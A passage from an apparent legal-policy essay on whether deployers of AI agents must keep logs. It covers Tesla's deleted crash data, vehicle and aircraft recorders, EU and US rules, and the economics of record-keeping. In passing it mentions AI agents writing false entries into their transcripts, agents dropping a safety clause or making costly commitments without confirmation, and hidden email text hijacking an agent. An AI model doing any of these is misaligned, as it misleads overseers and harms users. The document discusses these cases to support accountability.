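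Nobody knows how far the missing data affected the award. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that accusations of a cover-up had inflamed the jury and should have been excluded. According to the motion, Bloom ruled that the company's handling of data after the crash could not justify punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that jurors had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Neither is a neutral witness, since Tesla wanted a new trial and the plaintiffs' expert was guessing at the jury's reasons.

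In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups asked that court to throw out the award, and the appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The standard event data recorder would not have resolved this dispute. Its fields could show McGee's speed and whether he braked, but not that the car had detected a person and planned a path through her. Extending the recording to 20 seconds would not add that information. The decisive evidence was in a file that Tesla had designed for its own use and that ordinary commercial tools could not read. Tesla had programmed the car to delete the file once the company had its own copy.

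The hacker told the Washington Post that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not recover such data today. If he is right, and Tesla could not find a future victim's snapshot, the victim might have to go to trial without it.

Better records would sometimes help Tesla. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal crash investigators found in July 2026 that a driver who killed a 76-year-old woman in her Texas home had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Every standard recorder has to store pedal position, and a finding of this kind largely clears the manufacturer.

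### Do recorders prevent crashes?

Carmakers learn from recorder files, so recorders probably save some lives through better airbags and brakes. NHTSA has never been able to quantify this benefit. It adopted rules in 2006 and 2024 without estimating how many deaths they would prevent, because it could not tell how much of a later safety improvement came from better crash data.

A recorder could also make people drive more carefully because they know it is collecting evidence. The best-known study of this effect is a field trial by Wouters and Bos, published in 2000. It covered 840 vehicles in company fleets in the Netherlands and Belgium, of which 270 had recorders. Wouters and Bos compared accident rates before and after installation with those of similar vehicles without recorders, and estimated that recorders cut accidents by about 20%.

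The trial had weaknesses. Companies agreed to take part, and the researchers matched the vehicles instead of assigning recorders at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The estimate also averages across fleets that did different work and had different results. Most importantly, the drivers knew that their employer could check the recordings and discuss them.

In a study published in 2010 for the federal truck safety regulator, Hickman and Hanowski examined a more active form of monitoring at two US trucking companies. Cameras recorded sudden braking or swerving, and managers used the clips to coach drivers. The rate of safety-related events per mile fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. But the study had no comparison group, lasted only a few months, and mostly counted events that were not crashes. Drivers may simply have learned to avoid the movements that triggered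 the cameras.

The studies suggest that the benefit comes mainly from somebody reading the recordings and talking to the driver, so neither is much of a guide to the recorder in a private car. Many owners do not know they have one, though the owner's manual must mention it, and nobody looks at the file unless there is a crash.

### Aircraft recorders

Airliners have carried compulsory flight data recorders since the late 1950s and cockpit voice recorders since the 1960s. Newer US airliners must store at least 88 kinds of measurement from the last 25 hours of flight, while voice recorders have typically kept the last two hours. Airlines can't avoid the evidence by removing a recorder, because they may operate normal flights without one only for short periods allowed for repairs.

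Pilots objected to having their conversations recorded, and the law restricts what others may do with the recordings:

- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, may not release the audio to the public. It publishes only the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant.
- A person suing over a crash can normally use only the published transcript. A judge may order the release of more after listening in private, if the person could not otherwise get a fair trial.
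- The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots, does not use voice recordings to fine them or take away their licences.

EU law similarly lets a court or prosecutor obtain a voice recording for other purposes only if the competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future safety investigations.

The restrictions are much weaker for flight data. Families of crash victims can usually obtain the measurements of altitude, speed and controls and use them in court. The protection therefore covers what people said and leaves most evidence of what the aircraft did available. The bargain was also workable because airlines were required to install recorders and did not need limits on use (one possible remedy for AI logs) as an incentive.

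Airlines also have less to gain from ignorance than the deployer in the economic model. For deaths on international flights, the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability, makes the airline pay up to a fixed amount without proof of fault. The airline is also liable above that amount unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. It needs records to prove this, and the victim needs fewer records than if they had to prove fault.

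A car's recorder locks its file automatically, but someone still has to remember to stop an aircraft's voice recorder before it records over the evidence. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet soon after take-off. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the emergency. Congress responded later that year by requiring 25-hour voice recorders, which give people more time to remember to stop them.

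### What carries over to AI agents

Four features of these recorders would have helped the customer who ate the peanut.

| Feature | In vehicles | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sudden change in speed, an airbag firing or a change of control | Any edit to a safety clause, refused permission or human override |
| Minimum fields | Speed, pedals, belts, airbags; software version under UN rules | Instructions in force, material read, commands sent, software version, approvals |
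| Custody | A locked file in the owner's car | A locked copy that neither the meal maker nor the software vendor can delete alone |
| Access | A reading tool on public sale; owner's consent or a court order | A published format; a court order or an equivalent right for victims |

The recorder's trigger would need the most adjustment for AI agents. A car crash is easy to detect because the car stops suddenly. Removing the peanut clause produced no such signal, and the agent had no reason to treat that night as unusual. A complaint would be a clear trigger, but this one came too late for a 30-day buffer to still hold the record.

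UN Regulation 157 is therefore a better model than Part 563, because it makes the car record certain events whether or not anything goes wrong. The meal maker could likewise save a locked record whenever the agent changes a contract. If the agent edits 2,000 contracts a year and each record takes 100 kilobytes, the records would total about 200 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. But somebody would have to decide in advance which actions matter, and a list written for contracts would miss a harmful false statement the agent posted about a competitor.

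Records of who was in control would also be useful for AI agents. The UN recorder can show whether the driver or the car made a mistake, which a Part 563 recorder can't. A purchasing agent's log could similarly show whether a manager approved an edit, how long the approval took, and whether the agent had asked for help. If a manager approved a 40-page contract two seconds after it appeared, the log would be good evidence that the manager hadn't read it.

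A field like the one that marks a car recorder's file as complete would also be valuable in AI records, though it would not catch false entries like those some of OpenAI's agents put in their transcripts. A car's recorder avoids that problem by taking its readings from sensors rather than from the driver's account.

The clearest lesson from Benavides is that it matters who holds the record. Event data recorders work partly because the file stays in the wreck, where police can seize it. In Benavides, the car sent its snapshot to Tesla and discarded its own copy, so the victims had to rely on the defendant to search for it. An AI agent's transcript is often stored on the deployer's or vendor's server from the start, so leaving the only copy with either would repeat the problem.

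A vehicle recorder's short buffer, however, would be inadequate for the agent. Twenty seconds is usually enough for a car crash, because the driver's last actions and the physical cause happen close together. The cause of the agent's edit might be an instruction somebody wrote in March or a preference the agent saved after an earlier negotiation, so a useful record would have to include the instructions in force and whatever the agent had stored from earlier work.

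Vehicle recorders also use the same few measurements for every car. The decisive input to an AI agent might be one sentence on a supplier's web page, which no regulation could specify in advance, so the log would have to keep the whole page, and sometimes whole emails. Part 563 avoids most privacy problems by excluding personal information, but an agent log that did the same might omit the cause of an incident.

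AI deployers would also have different incentives from carmakers. A rule modelled on Part 563 would specify the format of agent records but let deployers keep none. Standard, readable records would make it easier for victims to prove their cases against companies that kept them, but not against companies that did not. In the economic model, this raises s1 and leaves s0 unchanged. Carmakers accepted such a rule because the files usually helped them, but a company with a careless agent could switch off its logs and still comply.

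## What current AI law requires deployers to record

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, goes further than the American rules on car recorders. It requires makers of certain AI systems to build in automatic logging, and companies that use those systems to keep the logs they control. EU lawmakers adopted it in 2024, but these duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

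The duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits. Annex I covers AI that serves a safety function in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Neither list includes buying ingredients, so the meal maker's purchasing agent would probably need no log in Europe, even though its mistake put a customer in intensive care. The recruiter whose agent ranked 300 job applicants would have to comply.

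### The AI Act's three articles on logs

In the Act, the "provider" is the company that markets an AI system under its own name. For a recruitment tool, the provider is the software vendor. The AI company whose language model runs inside the tool is usually only a supplier to the vendor.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people notice when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and monitor it once it is in use. The Act prescribes no log format, and it lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result.

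Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. *Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes online, sets the matching duty for deployers in paragraph 6. They must keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, "to the extent such logs are under their control". The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

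A deployer or provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. As with the SEC's texting fines, a regulator would not have to show that anyone was harmed.

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been long enough for the cumin log, because the customer fell ill after five weeks. It may be too short for a job applicant who discovers a year later that an agent marked down everyone from one neighbourhood. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. Companies that want to hold as little data as possible will probably keep logs for only six months, although the Act requires a longer period where the system's purpose calls for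 one.

The content of the logs is a bigger weakness. An entry showing that the recruiter's agent ranked applicant 212 last at 2:03 p.m. doesn't show what the agent read or what instructions it had. Someone rerunning the agent to find the cause would need both. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, including the main elements of the decision and the part that AI played. An employer whose logs lack this information may struggle to give an honest explanation.

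A literal reading of Article 12 also leaves a gap, because a system that can record events complies even if someone has switched recording off. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so the provider can close the gap by telling them to leave logging on. If the instructions don't mention logging, the deployer can still argue that it kept every log the system generated.

### Duties that depend on noticing

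Deployers must also monitor a high-risk system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using it. If they identify a serious incident, they must report it immediately.

These triggers give deployers an incentive not to notice problems. "Reason to consider" is close to constructive knowledge, so unread logs full of errors could satisfy it. "Identified" suggests that someone at the company actually recognised the incident. A recruiter that never opened its logs could say that it had identified nothing, but it would then have trouble showing that it had monitored the system. The Act handles unread logs better than the willful-blindness test does, because failing to look can itself be a breach.

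### Can a deployer leave control elsewhere?

Deployers must keep logs only if the logs are "under their control", which gives them an incentive to store logs on someone else's servers. But the Act does not define control, and a regulator could reasonably interpret it to include logs that a hosting company stores for the deployer or that the deployer can download at any time. The table below applies the rules to the recruiter.

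| Where the logs are | Who must keep them |
|---|---|
| On the recruiter's own servers | The recruiter |
| On the vendor's servers, and the recruiter can download them | The vendor, and probably the recruiter too |
| On the vendor's servers, with no access for the recruiter | The vendor |
| With the AI company that supplies the model | Neither article clearly applies; it depends on the supplier's contract with the vendor |
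| Nowhere, because logging was off | Nobody, though the recruiter may have broken the instructions for use |

A deployer can therefore escape the duty to keep a log, but the vendor usually still has to keep it for six months. This is an improvement on the cumin case, where the vendor had no duty to keep the transcript. The rejected applicant would still have to find out which vendor has the log and persuade a court to order its release. The Act gives regulators access to logs but gives applicants no direct right to them.

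Transcripts held by the AI company are harder to secure. Article 25, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. A vendor that needs the model's transcripts for its own logs would therefore have grounds to ask for them, but it has little reason to ask if a bare list of events satisfies Article 12.

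A deployer that leaves everything to the vendor can also end up with the provider's duties. Suppose the recruiter uses a general office agent, sold for scheduling and email, to rank applicants. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider. The recruiter would then have to meet Articles 12 and 19 itself. The original vendor wouldn't have to help if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. Many companies will use agents this way, because general-purpose agents can do almost any office task and employees may not ask which ones the vendor intended.

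### The postponed dates

EU lawmakers originally set August 2026 as the start for the Annex III uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products (Annex I). The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act with effect from July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 26 now applies from December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028 for the Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. No deployer has to keep logs under the Act before December 2, 2027.

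In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers attributed the delay in applying the rules to late technical standards and the slow setup of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a fair reason, since vendors can't easily design compliant logs before anyone has agreed what they should contain. But the delay also increases the number of systems that may never need logs, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption may not last long for AI agents, because vendors redesign them often.

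The Omnibus also added a power that resembles a litigation hold. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, may order an operator to retain all data and documents needed to check its compliance. The power covers AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, as well as systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It applies to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group of companies. The AI Office could therefore stop a developer from deleting data about an agent it built on its own model, but it couldn't stop the recruiter from deleting data. The AI Office may use the information it collects under these powers only to enforce the Act, so an injured person can't count on obtaining it.

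### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) has a stronger sanction for withholding evidence. Member states must implement the directive through national law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

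Suppose the truck driver whose lungs were damaged after an agent booked cleaning fluid as ordinary freight was injured in Europe and sues the software vendor, arguing that the agent was defective. Under Article 9, the driver must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, perhaps the booking and proof that the agent had made the same mistake before. The court must then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters if it consists of thousands of pages of transcripts. The vendor can request evidence it needs for its defense from the driver in the same way.

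Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the driver but adds several presumptions:

- If the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the driver shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever of them the driver could not prove.

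The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. A presumed defect doesn't establish that the defect caused the injury, but the court presumes causation if the harm is typical of the defect.

A presumption based on refusal works well against a vendor that hides a log, but less well against one that never made a log and so has nothing to disclose. The other presumptions partly fill this gap. The directive's preamble cites a product without the legally required logging equipment as an example of breaking a safety rule. A vendor that ignored Article 12 of the AI Act could therefore face a presumption of defect for not building a log, provided the logging rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. This is the closest that current EU law comes to penalising missing records in a victim's own lawsuit. It doesn't help the driver, though, because a freight-booking agent is probably not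 high-risk and so needs no log.

The directive covers deployers only in limited cases. It mainly targets the manufacturers of products and components, followed by importers and certain other sellers if the manufacturer is outside the EU. The meal maker would be liable for a peanut in its meals because it made the meals. In the case of the fumes, it only used the software, but it would count as the software's manufacturer if it had substantially modified the agent or built one for its own use. Building agents in-house is now common, so the second condition could cover many companies that consider themselves ordinary users of AI.

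The directive also compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and loss of personal data files.

### The directive the EU dropped

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 covering claims against people and companies at fault, including deployers. It would have let a court order the deployer of a high-risk system to disclose or preserve evidence about it. An injured person could have asked for this order before suing, after trying to get the evidence from the company. That would have solved much of the problem for the lawyer in the cumin case, who has 30 days to find out who holds the transcript. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care the missing evidence was meant to prove.

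Under the proposal, if a claimant proved certain kinds of fault, such as failing to monitor a system according to its instructions, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. For a high-risk system, a defendant could have avoided this presumption by showing that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence to prove the link. A deployer with good records would therefore have had a defence that one with no records lacked.

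In the economic model above, victims without records could prove their cases 20% of the time, and keeping records became the cheaper choice once that rate reached 41%. The causation rule could have brought victims' chances much closer to 41% in some cases. But the truck driver would still have had to prove fault, and for systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The disclosure rule would not have applied to the meal maker.

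The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against deployers now depend on the fault rules of 27 national legal systems, which differ on how easily a court can order a company to hand over its logs.

### Colorado and California

Congress has passed no equivalent of the AI Act, but state laws cover some of the same subjects. Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first broad one in the country, would have required deployers of high-risk systems to assess the risk of discrimination and keep the assessments for at least three years after they stopped using the system. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law is due to apply from January 1, 2027, and covers automated systems that influence important decisions in areas such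 as employment, lending and housing. Deployers will have to tell people who receive an unfavourable decision what part the system played, and keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

Those records could consist of little more than notices and procedures. A landlord might be able to prove that it sent every rejected tenant the right letter, but not what its agent had read about any of them. The state attorney general enforces the law, and rejected tenants cannot sue under it.

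California's employment rules come much closer to requiring an agent record. Since October 1, 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep automated-decision system data for four years, along with applications, personnel records and selection criteria. The term covers a system's inputs and outputs and the data used to customise it for a particular employer. Under the federal rule, the recruiter had to keep its agent's ranking for a year. In California, it must keep the ranking for four years, along with the material the agent used and probably any explanation the agent produced. This period is longer than the three years a worker normally has to complain to the state.

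The rule covers records that the employer creates or receives, so an employer could make the same argument as under federal law. If the agent's intermediate work stays on the vendor's servers and the vendor deletes it, the recruiter may say that it received only a ranking. That argument is weaker here than under federal law, because the rule expressly includes the data used in the decision, and the recruiter supplied most of that data.

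The Council also made testing relevant to discrimination claims. A court may consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that tested carefully therefore has a reason to keep the evidence, but if it found a problem and ignored it, its records would be strong evidence for the applicant.

California's AB 316 doesn't require deployers to keep records, but it limits the defenses they can use in court. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it isn't liable because the AI caused the harm autonomously. The meal maker couldn't escape liability in California by arguing that the agent deleted the testing clause on its own. It could still argue that something else caused the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others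 share the blame.

Deployers need evidence to use these remaining defences. To show that hidden text in the supplier's email hijacked the agent, the meal maker would have to produce the email and the agent's response to it. AB 316 therefore makes records somewhat more valuable to innocent deployers, but it has little effect on the others. If losing the defence raised the truck driver's chance of proving the case by five percentage points, with or without records, the deployer's yearly cost would rise to $25,000 without records and $44,000 with them. Keeping no records would still save it $19,000 a year, compared with $21,000 before.

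Federal officials may also prevent states from going further. In January 2026, the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that regulate AI, under an executive order President Trump signed the previous month. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the order aims to reduce compliance costs, particularly for start-ups, by attacking a "patchwork" of state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a court to block the law.

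### What federal prosecutors now ask

The same department wants companies to be able to explain what their AI did. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent all US attorneys and the heads of the department's divisions a memorandum on judging corporate compliance programmes. It applies to companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). Blanche issued it with a different task force, which the department formed in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

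The memorandum refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI. Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use the new term wherever the law allows, and *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence' under Trump order* (Goudsward, 2026) reported that the department extended this to court filings where appropriate. A footnote ties SI to the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Despite the new name, the guidance would therefore cover the purchasing agent and even a much simpler program that forecasts how much cumin to buy.

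Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms. In September 2024, the Justice Department added questions about AI to its guide for evaluating these programmes. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* quotes Nicole Argentieri, who then headed the Criminal Division, on the danger of false approvals and documents generated by AI. Blanche's memorandum supplements the guide.

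*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors should evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of both the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions surrounding its use of AI and what the system itself did. Suggested questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

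Human warnings are what a company avoiding knowledge would least want to record. The meal maker might have a perfect log of the agent's contract edits but no trace of the spring alerts or of the manager's decision to ignore them. Under Blanche's test, that gap would count against it. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors should also ask how managers learn of incidents and respond to them.

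Under the guidance, prosecutors should examine choices such as zero data retention. They should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the particular use, and whether the company kept other evidence. Suppose federal investigators look into the meal maker's false certificates to hospitals. If the company had used zero data retention but kept a full log on its own servers, the setting would hardly matter. If it had used the setting and kept no log of an agent that could delete allergen clauses, it would need a strong justification. The same choice would probably satisfy any prosecutor if the agent only suggested names for new soups.

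Robinson notes that it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that delete records to comply with privacy law. The guidance is two days old, and the task force may revise it.

### No new duty, but possible credit

Blanche's memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. An agent's unexpected behaviour is not a crime by itself, but a company can't escape the criminal law by handing a task to an agent. Prosecutors must prove the same things whether or not a company used AI, including that responsible staff had the state of mind the offence requires, such as knowledge, or willful blindness where the offence allows it. Companies can also face civil suits under the False Claims Act, according to a footnote.

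Under most statutes, poor controls don't necessarily prove a guilty state of mind. The memorandum mentions limited exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act, the anti-money-laundering law that the Bank of New England broke. A meal maker that keeps no logs might therefore avoid conviction despite a bad compliance programme, because nobody could prove what its manager knew.

Prosecutors may credit a programme that devoted appropriate attention and resources to AI, even if it failed to prevent a crime. They may regard prompt detection, followed by repairs and self-reporting, as strong evidence that the programme worked. Telling the agent to "follow the law" isn't enough by itself, and neither is a set of technical permissions. The memorandum also refers companies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September that calls for rigorous internal controls.

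This approach resembles the regime that Arlen and Kraakman recommend, in which a company that polices itself remains liable but pays less. However, Blanche doesn't say how large the discount will be, and in the economic model, keeping records was worth the cost to the deployer only if the discount exceeded 58%. The discount also depends on a prosecutor's judgement, so a company can't plan around it.

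The guidance will probably influence large companies that already fear federal investigations, such as banks and government contractors. Their lawyers can now cite it when an engineering team proposes to store nothing. It is less useful to the customer who ate the peanut, who can't sue over a failure to follow it. The customer's lawyer might offer it as evidence that a careful company keeps logs, but the meal maker would reply that the department expressly declined to require any, and a judge could accept either argument.

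### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must record | For how long | Consequence of having nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events | At least six months | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; possible presumption of defect if the system can't log |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) (same dates) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Logs the system generates, if the deployer controls them | At least six months | The same maximum fine, but no breach if someone else controls the logs |
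| Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | Mainly manufacturers, including software makers | Nothing; they must disclose relevant evidence they have | No set period | No automatic presumption if no evidence exists; withholding evidence leads to a presumption of defect |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Would have bound providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Nothing new; they would have had to disclose or preserve evidence on a court's order | As ordered | Presumed breach of duty for disobeying the order |
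| Colorado's law on automated decisions (from January 2027) | Deployers in areas such as hiring, lending and housing | Records showing compliance | At least three years | Action by the state attorney general |
| California's employment rules | Employers | Applications, personnel records and automated-decision system data | Four years | Breach of state civil rights rules; a court may assume the worst if the employer destroyed data |
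| California's AB 316 | Defendants that developed, modified or used AI | Nothing | None | No defence that the AI acted autonomously, and little evidence for other defences |
| Justice Department memorandum | No company; it guides prosecutors | Nothing specific | None | Less credit for the compliance programme in a federal criminal case |

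## Which record-keeping duties would reverse the incentive

None of these rules would have made the meal maker keep a log of the night its agent removed the peanut clause. In the economic model, the company pays $41,000 a year if it keeps agent records and $20,000 if it doesn't, even though records cut the total cost to society from $100,000 to $65,000. The law could reverse that incentive by making the company pay more when it keeps no records, or by reducing the legal risk of keeping them. Victims do much better under the first approach, because they can still use the records.

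### Fines for missing records

Suppose a law required deployers to log certain agent actions and fined those with no log $500,000. If inspectors caught one offender in ten each year, a deployer without records would expect to pay $50,000 a year in fines on top of $20,000 in damages. Keeping records would save it $29,000 a year. At that fine, keeping records would be cheaper as long as inspectors caught more than 4.2% of offenders a year.

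The SEC's fines over text messages are the obvious precedent, since the agency could punish a firm for failing to keep a record without knowing what the record contained. AI researchers have proposed similar duties for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the principle that authorised people must be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions. Under it, developers would build the logging, and deployers would adapt it to their own work and protect it from tampering. But this is only guidance, and the AI Act, which does carry fines, doesn't cover ordinary purchasing.

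A vague mandate fails because a deployer can comply by keeping records that prove nothing. The meal maker could spend $1,000 a year storing the time of each agent session and the name of the model. Those entries wouldn't prevent accidents or help victims, so the company would pay $21,000 in total, avoid the fine and save $20,000 compared with keeping useful records.

Agent software doesn't automatically produce useful records either. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) looks at consumer lending, where US law makes lenders give rejected applicants the main reasons. Most software for building agents produces logs good enough for fixing bugs, but in a working system at a regulated lender, none of it produced a record of each decision that could support such an explanation without extra engineering. One difficulty is that several agents may share a decision, with one fetching documents,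 another analysing them and a third combining the results.

A regulator would have to specify what the log contains and then test it. An inspector could pick ten contract edits at random and ask a meal maker to show what its AI agent read, what it changed and who approved each edit. These inspections take skilled staff, so a record-keeping mandate is most practical for a short list of dangerous actions.

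### Presumptions against deployers without logs

Courts could also make a missing log count against the company that should have kept it. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that whoever controls an agent's logging must preserve tamper-evident records of its prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and system state. If the logs are missing or selective, a court could treat that as evidence of defective design, draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof to the defendant. Yao proposes this because the developer or deployer most likely to face liability also controls the main evidence.

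One of Yao's cases is close to the cumin order. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

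Yao would have a court put four questions to the log:

- Did a person set the overall goal?
- Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk line, such as making a legal commitment or affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

The meal maker's log might show that staff told the agent to cut costs, that it dropped the testing clause to do so, that its permissions allowed this, and that nobody confirmed the change. The blame would then fall on whoever let the agent remove safety clauses without asking. With no log, the court would have to guess most of these facts.

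If a presumption raised the victim's chance of proving the case without records from 0.2 to 0.6, the deployer would pay $60,000 a year without records and $41,000 with them. The presumption doesn't depend on an inspector finding that records are missing, and the money goes to the injured person. A perfunctory log doesn't help the deployer either, provided the presumption applies whenever the log lacks the information the court needs. Careful companies gain most from keeping records. A deployer whose records would prove its fault in only a fifth of its accidents would pay $17,000 with them. A deployer would still prefer not to keep records only if it expected them to prove the victim's case more than 92% of the time.

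The presumption has to cover causation as well as carelessness. Otherwise the truck driver could still lose after proving that a careful company would have kept logs, because logs would have prevented only four in ten accidents.

Yao describes adverse inferences and spoliation sanctions as familiar tools, but American judges could do little with them here, because spoliation law doesn't cover a log that nobody made. A defective design argument works better against the software vendor than against a deployer that switched off the vendor's logging. A legislature would probably have to create the presumption, as the EU has done for manufacturers that withhold evidence. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against real court decisions.

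A presumption has less effect on a deployer with little money. An uninsured company with $1 million in assets can't pay more than that for any accident, so in the model it would pay $6,000 a year without records and $8,600 with them. The presumption makes records worthwhile only for companies that could pay about $2.1 million or more. It loses less of its effect when some victims never sue. Fewer lawsuits reduce the deployer's expected damages with or without records, and keeping records remains cheaper as long as more than one accident in eight ends in payment.

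### Protecting records from lawsuits

A safe harbor instead reduces the liability that records create for the deployer. Suppose the law limited the use of agent records in court so that victims' chance of proving their case was 0.2 with or without records. The deployer would pay $17,000 a year with records and $20,000 without. Victims would recover $12,000 of their $60,000 in expected harm, compared with $36,000 if the use of records were not limited.

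The safe harbor still helps victims if the deployer would otherwise keep no records. They recover a fifth of their losses either way, but there are fewer accidents, so their uncompensated losses fall from $80,000 to $48,000. If the deployer already keeps records, the safe harbor only takes evidence away, and uncompensated losses rise from $24,000 to $48,000. On these figures, victims gain overall only if the law persuades more than three deployers to start keeping records for every four that already did.

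American states have tried something similar with pollution. In the 1980s, companies began to worry that checking their own compliance with environmental law would create evidence that they knew of violations. *Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022) counts 27 states that have passed laws since 1993 giving these audits a privilege (a right to withhold them from courts and regulators), immunity from penalties, or both. Four more passed such laws and later repealed them or let them expire. The *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (a group of conservative legislators and businesses), reflects the usual argument that compliance depends on companies regularly examining themselves. It denies the privilege to companies that break the law deliberately or repeatedly, and lets a judge read a disputed report in private.

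The best available evidence suggests that these laws changed little. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report the results of the Conference's late-1990s survey of 988 manufacturing facilities.

| State's approach | Facilities that audited themselves | Auditing facilities that had ever disclosed a violation |
|---|---|---|
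| Privilege or immunity law | 78% | 28% |
| Official policy but no law | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 80% | 29% |

The differences in auditing were not statistically significant. Ninety percent of facilities said that a very important reason for auditing was to measure compliance and find violations before an inspector did. Stoner and Miller worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opposed the state laws, and only 41% of facilities responded. The facilities also all held major permits, so they faced inspections, but no inspector checks on the purchasing agent. The survey's findings may therefore apply less to a safe harbor for companies that nobody inspects.

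Texas received 2,421 notices of planned audits and 839 reports of violations in 2019, so companies do use its audit privilege law, but many of them might have audited without it. Hester, who has worked on disputes over audit privileges, concedes that nobody has comprehensive data on whether the privileges improve behaviour, and proposes a field experiment to find out.

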